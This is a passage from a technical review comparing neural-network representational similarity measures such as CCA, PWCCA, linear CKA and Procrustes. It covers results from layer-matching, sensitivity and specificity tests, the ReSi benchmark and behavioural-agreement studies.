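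Learning rate may also affect how far a network moves from its initial weights. Networks that move little keep more of their random starting representation, and such representations were far apart in the width experiment's untrained control. Comparing each network with its own initialization would show whether this contributes to the clusters.

If two kinds of network are trained with different learning rates, a difference in their CCA scores may come from the learning rates rather than from the architecture or dataset under study.

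### Whether middle layers converge

The evidence so far suggests that the middle layers of separately trained networks agree only partly. Two later studies seemed to disagree about this. Wang and colleagues found almost no agreement between these layers, while Kornblith and colleagues found that they correspond clearly.

Wang and colleagues count a set X of neurons from one network and a set Y from the other as a match if every neuron in X is close to some weighted sum of the neurons in Y, and vice versa. "Close" means that the remaining error is at most ε times the neuron's length. With ε = 0.5, for example, the weighted sum has to account for at least 75% of the neuron's squared length.

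If two pairs of sets are both matches, combining them gives another match, since having more neurons available never makes a neuron harder to reproduce. There is therefore one largest match that contains all the others. To find it, the algorithm starts with every neuron in both layers and removes any neuron that the other layer's remaining neurons can't reproduce. Each removal leaves fewer neurons for reproducing those in the other layer, so it can cause further removals. The algorithm stops when every remaining neuron can be reproduced. The similarity score is the share of all neurons that remain.

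In the small example from the start, neurons A and B span the same subspace as C and D, so all four neurons remain and the score is 1. This match contains no smaller one, because no single neuron in either layer is a multiple of one in the other. Wang and colleagues call this a simple match. Many small simple matches would mean that two networks share individual features, while a few large ones would mean that their layers match only as wholes.

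The study applied the method to two families of image classifiers, VGG networks and ResNets, with five networks for each architecture. The CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies between 91% and 95%. The study also tested a VGG network on ImageNet. The score was very low for most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. It varied little from one pair of networks to another.

Layers near the input and the output sometimes scored higher. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the networks seeing the same images, having few weights in their early filters, and needing to produce the same outputs. In their ImageNet networks, which had relatively low accuracy, even the layers near the output did not match. At both ends, hardly any individual neurons or small groups of neurons had counterparts in the other network.

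Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another. The most similar layer was nearly always the one at the same depth when they measured similarity with CKA, but rarely when they used CCA, SVCCA or PWCCA. They conclude that separately trained networks learn corresponding representations and that the earlier methods failed to detect them.

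### How both results can be true

Wang and colleagues measured how much of a layer another network can reproduce, while Kornblith and colleagues mainly asked which layer of another network is the closest. A layer can be closer to the corresponding layer of another network than to any other layer, even when most of its directions have no match there.

The scores also weight directions very differently. Suppose two layers, each with 64 neurons, share exactly ten directions, which divide 70% of the variance equally among them. The other 54 directions in each layer divide the remaining 30% equally and are unrelated to anything in the other layer. Suppose also that every direction is spread evenly over the neurons, so that the shared directions account for 70% of each neuron's squared length.

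| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of neurons in the largest match, ε = 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean CCA similarity | 0.16 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 0.16 |
| PWCCA | 0.40 |
| R² of linear regression | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.97 |

The same two layers have no match according to one score and are almost identical according to another. The matching score is 0 because the other layer explains only 70% of each neuron, and ε = 0.5 requires 75%. If ε were 0.6, the requirement would be 64%, so every neuron would pass and the score would be 1.

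Real layers probably resemble this example, since the networks that Kornblith and colleagues studied shared mainly their largest components. In the last hidden layer, the networks shared about ten dimensions, which matches the number of classes. In the other layers, too, the shared subspace was much smaller than the layer.

Separately trained networks seem to agree on a few strong directions in each layer and differ in many weak ones. Whether this counts as convergence depends on whether the weak directions matter. The deletion experiments on BERT described earlier suggest that some of them can matter, so CKA's high scores don't settle the question. The low scores that Wang and colleagues found don't settle it either. They ask whether networks learn different representations or whether subspace matching is the wrong measure.

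Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, argues for the second answer. Johnson notes that two layers with no match can still span isomorphic subspaces, meaning that some invertible linear map takes one to the other. But such a map exists between any two subspaces of the same dimension, including those of unrelated layers, so it is not evidence of similarity. The supporting example also contains an error. It depends on the two networks producing the same outputs, but they do not with the weights Johnson gives.

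### Is the agreement only about classes?

If the shared part of a layer has as many dimensions as there are classes, the networks may share only the grouping of images into classes. This would be a much weaker kind of convergence, since any network that predicts the labels correctly must group the images this way.

Kornblith and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. They computed CKA separately for the images of each class and averaged the results. The values were similar to those for all images together, so the networks also seem to arrange images similarly within each class. Each class contains only a tenth of the images, which raises the CKA expected by chance, so the similarity within classes may be somewhat overstated.

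They also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ones trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The early layers were similar across the two datasets, but the later layers were not. The labels can't explain the similarity in the early layers, because the two sets of networks learned different labels.

The restricted subspace of early layers can't fully explain their high scores either. CKA was much lower between trained and untrained networks than between trained networks. If the architecture alone determined the early layers' scores, the two would have been about the same.

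Networks with and without batch normalization had similar representations according to CKA, although the networks without it were less accurate (91.5% against 93.9%). The representations differed most in the last convolutional layer. When Kornblith and colleagues compared networks of different depths, the extra layers of the deeper network fell between the layers of the shallower one, which suggests that a deeper network goes through similar stages in smaller steps.

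SVCCA showed no clear pairing of layers when Kornblith and colleagues compared a plain convolutional network with a 14-layer residual network, and their SVCCA results resembled those of Raghu and colleagues. The finding that two architectures agree mainly in their lower layers may therefore be due as much to SVCCA as to the networks. Kornblith and colleagues used the whole CIFAR-10 training set for these comparisons, to compute the CCA-based scores from as many examples as possible.

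CCA does better on Transformers. Kornblith and colleagues also trained ten Transformers to translate English into German and compared their encoders on 75,804 tokens. All layers had the same width, and the researchers could usually identify the corresponding layer with any of the scores, including the CCA-based ones. CCA can therefore detect corresponding layers in some networks. Unequal widths and flattened layers with too few examples probably contribute to its failures in convolutional networks.

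### Recurrent networks that solve the same task

The comparisons so far mostly involved one architecture at a time. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues varied the architecture systematically in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), using tasks simple enough for them to work out how each network solved them. Neuroscientists use recurrent networks as models of brain circuits, and often judge a model by how well its activity matches recorded brain activity under a method such as CCA.

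Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 networks per task. They combined four recurrent architectures, from the simplest kind to LSTMs, with two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularization, and trained each of the 96 configurations from 30 random initializations.

In the first task, a network receives three streams of inputs, which are usually 0 but occasionally 1 or −1. It has to report the last nonzero value in each stream, so it must store three bits. In the second task, the network receives a constant number and produces a sine wave whose frequency depends on that number. In the third, it adds up one of two noisy streams while ignoring the other. All configurations learned the tasks well, except that LSTMs with rectified linear activations, which set negative values to zero, did not train effectively on the sine-wave task, so they were left out of the analysis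 of that task.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the networks' activity with SVCCA, typically keeping enough components to explain about 95% of the variance. When they mapped the SVCCA distances in two dimensions, the networks grouped by architecture and by activation function. CKA gave similar groupings. In some cases, a trained network was closer to an untrained network of its own type than to a trained network of another type.

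Training made the convolutional networks of Morcos and colleagues much more similar to each other, but those networks all shared one design. When networks differ in design, the choice of architecture can affect the score more than whether a network has learned the task. Untrained networks of the same type are therefore a useful baseline for studies that compare architectures, in addition to the chance level.

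Maheswaranathan and colleagues then compared how the networks worked by looking for their fixed points. A fixed point is a state that a network stays in, or leaves only very slowly, while its input is constant. In the memory task, a representative network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three bits. It also had unstable fixed points, from which the activity moves to a stable one.

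To compare these structures, they started each network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded where it ended up. This gave a graph of the fixed points and the probabilities of moving between them. The graphs were very similar across all architectures and activation functions, even though the SVCCA scores differed systematically. The sine-wave networks also shared a structure, with one fixed point in the middle of each oscillation. Near that point, the network's natural frequency followed the requested frequency, with only small differences between architectures.

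The agreement is less surprising for the memory task than it would be for a task with many possible solutions. A network needs at least eight stable states to hold three bits for as long as necessary, so the task determines part of the graph. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also excluded the networks, fewer than 10% of the total, that did not have the most common number of fixed points. The task does not determine the unstable points or the routes between states, but these were similar too.

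The memory task also helps show which differences SVCCA detected. In every architecture, the activity roughly traced the corners of a three-dimensional cube. An invertible linear map can turn any cube into any other, so if the activity had consisted only of these corners, all the networks would have had a similarity of 1. The differences must come from the paths between the corners, distortions of the cube, or activity in further dimensions. These could well depend on the activation function but have little effect on what the network stores.

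In neuroscience, a higher SVCCA score for one model than for another is therefore weak evidence that its computation is closer to the brain's. The model may score higher only because its activation function transforms its activity in a more brain-like way.

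## Tests in which the right answer was known

Nobody knows how similar two trained layers are, so arguments over CCA, PWCCA and CKA are hard to settle. Morcos and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial layers in their planted-signal test. For real networks, researchers have chosen comparisons where they could argue beforehand what the right answer was, then checked which scores gave it. These arguments rest on assumptions about what similarity should mean, which sometimes contradict each other.

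### Finding the same layer in another network

In their layer-matching test, Kornblith and colleagues counted how often a layer in one network was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. They used the ten CIFAR-10 networks described earlier, which have ten layers each and differ only in their random initialization, and left out the logits.

They repeated the test on the encoders of their ten translation Transformers. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, and each sublayer performs four operations in order: normalizing the layer, rescaling each channel, applying attention or a feed-forward network, and adding the sublayer's input to its output. The table gives the percentage of correct matches, with one column for each place where they recorded the Transformer activations.

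| Score | Convolutional networks | Transformers, after normalization | After rescaling | After attention or feed-forward | After addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
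| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |

With nine candidate layers, guessing would be right 11% of the time, and PWCCA did no better in the convolutional networks. Mean CCA did much worse, so its errors must have been systematic. Linear CKA was almost always right.

In the Transformers, mean CCA, mean squared CCA and PWCCA all matched layers correctly between 85% and 96% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Each beat linear CKA in three of the four columns. The paper's abstract mentions only that CKA, unlike CCA, can reliably match layers across initializations, a contrast that holds for the convolutional networks but not for the Transformers.

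### How width misleads the search

The convolutional layers differ greatly in width, while the Transformer layers are all equally wide. This matters because the score expected by chance depends on the width of the wider of the two layers being compared.

Kornblith and colleagues do not say how they arranged the convolutional activations in a matrix, but they very probably flattened them. The grid shrinks from 32 × 32 near the input to 6 × 6 near the output, so positions in different layers do not correspond. They also remark that the final pooling layer has only 64 units, but the layer before it would have had 64 too if they had averaged each channel over the image.

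The table shows what this implies for mean squared CCA with all 50,000 training images. The calculation is not in the paper.

| Layer | Neurons when flattened | Chance level with its counterpart | Chance level with a first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 16,384 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 to 5 | 8,192 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 7 and 8 | 2,304 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 9 (pooling) | 64 | 0.001 | 0.33 |

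Two separately trained networks share about ten dimensions at the pooling layer. If they shared nothing else, the true mean squared similarity between their pooling layers would be 10/64 = 0.16. A completely unrelated first layer would score 0.33, so the search would pick the first layer instead.

If chance alone determined the scores, mean squared CCA would match each of layers 3 to 9 with layer 1 or 2. Layers 1 and 2 would tie at 0.33 with every candidate. Even if real similarity always broke these ties correctly, the method would be right for two layers out of nine, or 22%. The observed accuracy was 10.6%.

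Plain mean CCA has a further bias. The squared chance correlations between a wide layer and a narrow one all lie close to their average, but those between two wide layers spread out, which lowers the average of their square roots. The large-sample distribution gives a mean CCA similarity of 0.50 for two unrelated first layers and 0.57 for an unrelated first layer and pooling layer. Wide layers would therefore be matched with narrow ones, and vice versa, so no layer would be matched with its counterpart. The observed accuracy of 1.4% is close to the predicted 0%.

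In the Transformers, chance raises every candidate's score by the same amount, so it does not favour any of them. The amount is probably small. Kornblith and colleagues don't state the width, but the original Transformer came in widths of 512 and 1,024, which would give chance levels of about 0.007 and 0.014 with 75,804 tokens. The real chance level is somewhat higher because the tokens come from only 3,000 sentences and so are not independent.

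### How much of the failure is due to sample size

CCA is invariant to invertible linear maps in both kinds of network, so this invariance alone can't explain the failure. Still, two other results suggest that using more images would not have fully fixed the problem.

Kornblith and colleagues tried SVCCA with a range of thresholds, and none of them revealed the layer structure. Keeping fewer components lowers the score expected by chance, so this should have helped if chance were the whole problem. But a threshold set as a fixed share of variance keeps different numbers of components in different layers, and SVCCA divides by the smaller number. This favours candidates that keep many components, even with unlimited data, because a layer with thousands of directions can predict more of a 64-neuron layer than another 64-neuron layer can.

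Linear regression found 45.4% of the matches with the same images and widths. Unlike PWCCA, it squares the weights and correlations and counts the part of a wider layer that has no counterpart in the narrower one. Neither difference removes the chance correlations. But separately trained networks mainly share their strong directions, so giving those directions more weight raises the right layer's score enough to overcome some of the bias.

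Sample size, unequal widths and equal weighting of weak directions therefore probably all contributed. One could separate their effects by averaging each channel over the image and drawing 16 channels at random from every layer. All layers would then be equally wide and the chance level would be 0.0003, so any remaining failure would have to come from how CCA treats the directions. The Transformer results suggest that CCA would do fairly well in this test.

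The test also assumes that a layer's closest match in another network is the layer at the same depth. Two networks could carry out the same step at different depths. A layer that varies a lot from one training run to the next could also be closer to a stable neighbouring layer than to its own counterpart. These possibilities could explain an accuracy somewhat below 100%, but hardly one of 1.4%.

### Sensitivity and specificity

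In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt test whether a similarity score responds to changes that affect how a network functions (sensitivity) but not to changes that don't (specificity).

Besides PWCCA and linear CKA, they tested the orthogonal Procrustes distance. This distance rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining error. For centered layers scaled to the same total size (‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1), it is

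2 − 2 × (sum of the singular values of XᵀY).

Mean CCA uses the same sum, but whitens the layers first, so unlike Procrustes it ignores differences in variance.

To check specificity, Ding and colleagues compared five pairs of BERT base models whose pretraining differed only in the random seed. Measured by PWCCA, the seventh layer of one model was further from its counterpart in the other model than from any other layer of its own model. Measured by CKA, it was closer to its counterpart than to the fourth or tenth layer of its own model. Procrustes could distinguish layers once they were four or five layers apart.

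This result is compatible with PWCCA's success at matching Transformer layers, because the two tests compare different distances. Layer matching only compares candidates within the other network, so if a new seed adds roughly the same distance to all of them, their order doesn't change. The BERT test compares distances between networks with distances within one, so the added distance affects its result.

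Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialization adds noise mainly to unimportant components, while layers of the same network preserve them. The layers probably do preserve them, since each BERT layer adds its output to its input. PWCCA then scores layers of the same network as more similar because they share many weak directions.

To test sensitivity, they deleted BERT's smallest principal components, as described earlier. They counted a deletion as detected when the reduced layer was further from the original than the same layer of a model trained with another seed was. The table gives the results for the last layer. Accuracy refers to the sentiment classifier, for which guessing gives 50%.

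| Score | Share of components deleted before detection | Accuracy at that point (80% before deletion) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

PWCCA detected the damage earliest, even though its bar was high because different seeds already produce large PWCCA distances.

The reduced layer spans part of the original layer's subspace, so every canonical correlation between them is 1. If PWCCA averaged only over the remaining directions, the score would also be 1, however many components were deleted. Ding and colleagues must therefore have got this result by counting each deleted direction as a correlation of 0. Other PWCCA code may not do this, in which case it would not detect the deletion.

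### Rank correlation with accuracy

Both checks treat a difference as either important or not. Ding and colleagues also measured how closely the scores follow gradual changes in accuracy. They used the most accurate representation in a set as a reference and computed how far each of the others was from it and how much they differed in accuracy. They then measured the rank correlation between distance and difference in accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that representations further from the reference always differ more in accuracy.

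They used four kinds of task for the language models:

- **Layer depth.** The set contains all 12 layers of ten BERT base models. Accuracy is that of a linear classifier on one of two datasets, QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) or SST-2 (is a film review positive?).
- **Deleted components.** The set contains ten BERT models at 14 levels of deletion, with SST-2 accuracy.
- **Fine-tuning seed.** The set contains 100 models fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another. Accuracy is measured on HANS, where the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it.
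- **Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds.** The set contains 100 smaller BERT models, tested on antonyms and on numerical reasoning.

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* gives the plain mean CCA results only in an appendix, separately for each layer. The table shows their averages over layers, calculated in the same way as the published averages for the other scores.

| Task | Mean CCA | PWCCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes |
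|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer depth, QNLI | 0.849 | 0.763 | 0.876 | 0.862 |
| Layer depth, SST-2 | 0.857 | 0.829 | 0.905 | 0.890 |
| Deleted components, SST-2 | 0.753 | 0.870 | 0.751 | 0.860 |
| Fine-tuning seed, HANS | 0.581 | 0.568 | 0.462 | 0.551 |
| Both seeds, antonyms | 0.214 | 0.204 | 0.227 | 0.243 |
| Both seeds, numbers | −0.005 | 0.031 | 0.122 | 0.071 |
| Average | 0.542 | 0.544 | 0.557 | 0.580 |

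CKA does best on layer depth, PWCCA does best on deleted components, and Procrustes is close to the best on most tasks. The averages are too close to be a good reason to choose one score over another.

PWCCA's weights are meant to correct the plain mean of the canonical correlations, but they did not help overall in Ding and colleagues' benchmark. In the paper's appendix, mean CCA did better than PWCCA on both layer-depth tasks and slightly better on HANS, and much worse only on deleted components. (The appendix prints p-values of 1 beside the mean CCA results for layer depth, which points to a reversed sign somewhere. A strong positive correlation is far more plausible than a strong negative one, since PWCCA uses the same canonical correlations.) These results don't support the paper's stated reason for leaving the two unweighted CCA averages out of the main text, which was that PWCCA performed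 far better.

In the HANS test, the 100 models did about equally well on ordinary MNLI sentences, but their HANS accuracies ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the distances from ordinary MNLI sentences only, but these distances still partly predicted how the models would differ on unusual sentences. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.609 for mean CCA and 0.574 for PWCCA, but only 0.192 for CKA. When Ding and colleagues resampled the models 2,000 times, PWCCA was reliably better than CKA in layers 8 to 12, but not in any earlier layer.

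So some of the apparent lack of specificity was real information. The seed changes something in the weak directions that affects behaviour on HANS, and CKA largely misses it. None of the scores did well when both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied, so this result may not carry over to models with different pretraining.

There are no PWCCA results for images. Ding and colleagues trained 100 residual networks on CIFAR-10 but could not compute PWCCA because there were fewer test images than neurons. CKA and Procrustes had rank correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5 for layer depth and close to zero for accuracy on corrupted images.

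### The ReSi benchmark

The broadest comparison is by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*. It covers 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images, and it mostly compares the last hidden layers of networks. It has six tests:

1. Pairs of networks with a larger difference in accuracy should be less similar.
2. Pairs whose individual predictions differ more should be less similar.
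3. Networks trained with the same share of random labels should be more similar to each other than to networks trained with a different share.
4. The same should hold for networks whose training data contained equally reliable shortcuts, which are artificial features that give away the label.
5. The same should hold for networks trained with the same amount of data augmentation, which means altering the training inputs in ways that leave the label unchanged.
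6. Within one network, layers that are closer together should be more similar.

The table shows results for GraphSAGE on Flickr (graphs), BERT on SST-2 (text) and ResNet18 on 100 ImageNet classes (images), in that order. Tests 1, 2 and 6 report rank correlations. Tests 3 to 5 report how well a measure separates same-group pairs of networks from other pairs, with 1 for perfect separation. On tests 3 to 5, random scoring would give a result equal to the share of pairs that are from the same group, which is 0.17 for five groups of five networks and 0.44 for two groups of five.

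| Test | PWCCA | SVCCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accuracy | −0.05 / −0.33 / −0.02 | 0.01 / −0.08 / 0.29 | 0.27 / −0.06 / 0.36 | 0.28 / −0.14 / 0.21 |
| 2. Predictions | 0.38 / −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.23 / 0.47 / 0.21 | 0.58 / 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.63 / 0.40 / 0.24 |
| 3. Random labels | 0.44 / 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.66 / 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.49 / 0.72 |
| 4. Shortcuts | 0.43 / 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.36 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.38 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.43 / 1.00 |
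| 5. Augmentation | 0.57 / 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.67 / 0.61 / 0.40 | 0.75 / 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.76 / 0.52 / 0.71 |
| 6. Layer order | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.44 / 0.64 / 0.20 | 0.89 / 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.55 |

CKA does better than PWCCA in 15 of the 18 comparisons and ties in one. PWCCA does better in the other two, which test layer order in the graph network and BERT. It orders BERT's layers perfectly but does very badly on ResNet18, whose layers change in width and grid size with depth. The layer-matching test showed the same contrast.

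Across all datasets and architectures, Klabunde and colleagues found that CCA-based measures generally did worse than measures that align two layers directly, compare similarities between examples, or compare each example's nearest neighbours. But no measure did well everywhere. CKA ranked first on text, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs, while Procrustes was consistently in the top half. For images, they recommend Jaccard similarity, a little-used measure of how many of an example's nearest neighbours are the same in both layers.

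Sample size probably explains much of PWCCA's poor result on text. ReSi used the 872 sentences in SST-2's validation set, and BERT base has 768 neurons per layer. With so few sentences, at least 768 + 768 − 871 = 665 of the 768 canonical correlations are exactly 1 whatever the layers contain, so at most 103 can distinguish one pair of models from another. The eigenspace overlap score, which is essentially mean squared CCA for layers of equal width, has almost the same pattern of failures on this dataset. SVCCA, which drops components before running CCA, had a correlation of 0.47 with differences in predictions, compared with −0.32 for PWCCA.

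ReSi's text example is therefore a good reason to avoid PWCCA on small datasets, but it is poor evidence of how PWCCA would perform with enough sentences. The perfect score for layer order is compatible with this explanation, because the forced correlations raise the similarity scores of all pairs of layers alike.

The third test has a different weakness. Morcos and colleagues had found with PWCCA that networks trained on the same shuffled labels were no more similar to each other than to networks trained on true labels. If that is correct, the grouping that ReSi tests for does not exist for such networks, and an accurate measure could lose points. In the image example, however, CKA and SVCCA both separated the groups perfectly, which suggests that the groups can be real.

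### Agreement in behaviour

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, looked at behaviour in more detail. They compared 19 trained and untrained vision models on 20 datasets. Some datasets kept the ImageNet classes but altered the images, for instance by distorting their style, and others introduced new tasks. They trained a linear readout on each model's activations, then compared the readouts' decisions on new images, including whether two models gave similar class probabilities, confused the same classes, and made mistakes on the same images.

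The behavioural comparisons generally agreed with each other more than the similarity scores did. Procrustes and linear CKA matched behaviour best, ahead of mean CCA. Procrustes and CKA also separated trained from untrained models best, but a measure that softly matches individual neurons was better at separating convolutional networks from Transformers.

Like CCA, a linear readout with no penalty on its weights is unaffected by invertible linear maps, so in that respect this design suits CCA. But a readout for ten classes needs at most nine directions to decide between them, whereas mean CCA averages over every direction in the narrower layer. Two models can therefore agree on all the directions that matter to the readout and still have a low mean CCA similarity, because the average includes all the other directions too.

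### What counts as the right answer

The tests give conflicting results partly because random seeds play different roles in them. In layer matching and the BERT specificity test, differences between seeds are noise and should not affect the score. In the HANS task and the first two ReSi tests, the networks differ only in their seeds, and the score should reflect the consequences. CKA does better when seed differences count as noise, while the CCA family does better on HANS. A score computed only from ordinary inputs cannot directly distinguish harmless variation from variation that affects behaviour on other inputs.

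They also disagree about whether origin or behaviour should decide which representations count as similar. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses origin, so a good measure should group artificial networks with the same architecture and training method and separate the rest. In brain recordings, it should separate cortical regions and match the same region across subjects. Bo and colleagues consider behaviour more informative, because neuroscientists often take high similarity between a model and the brain as a sign that they serve the same function. Two architectures that make the same decisions should look different under the first criterion and similar under the second, so no single score can satisfy both.

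Even behaviour can check a measure of representations in only one direction. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks' outputs differ substantially, their representations must differ in some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But different representations can still produce similar outputs, so they conclude that we can't generally expect measures of representations and measures of behaviour to correlate.

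In an experiment, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) counted two representations as functionally similar if the accuracy achieved with one was more than 95% of the accuracy achieved with the other. As the paper's own measure of representational similarity approached 1, the probability of functional similarity also approached 1, but functional similarity was also common when the representations were dissimilar. This was true whether the measure allowed only rotations, rotations with rescaling, or any linear map plus a constant.

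The rank correlations in these benchmarks penalize a score for reflecting real differences that don't affect behaviour, so a correlation of 0.5 may be reasonable for an accurate score. A fairer test would check only whether a high score reliably means similar behaviour. Mean CCA can fail that test when the layers differ in width, since a narrow layer contained in a wide one scores 1.
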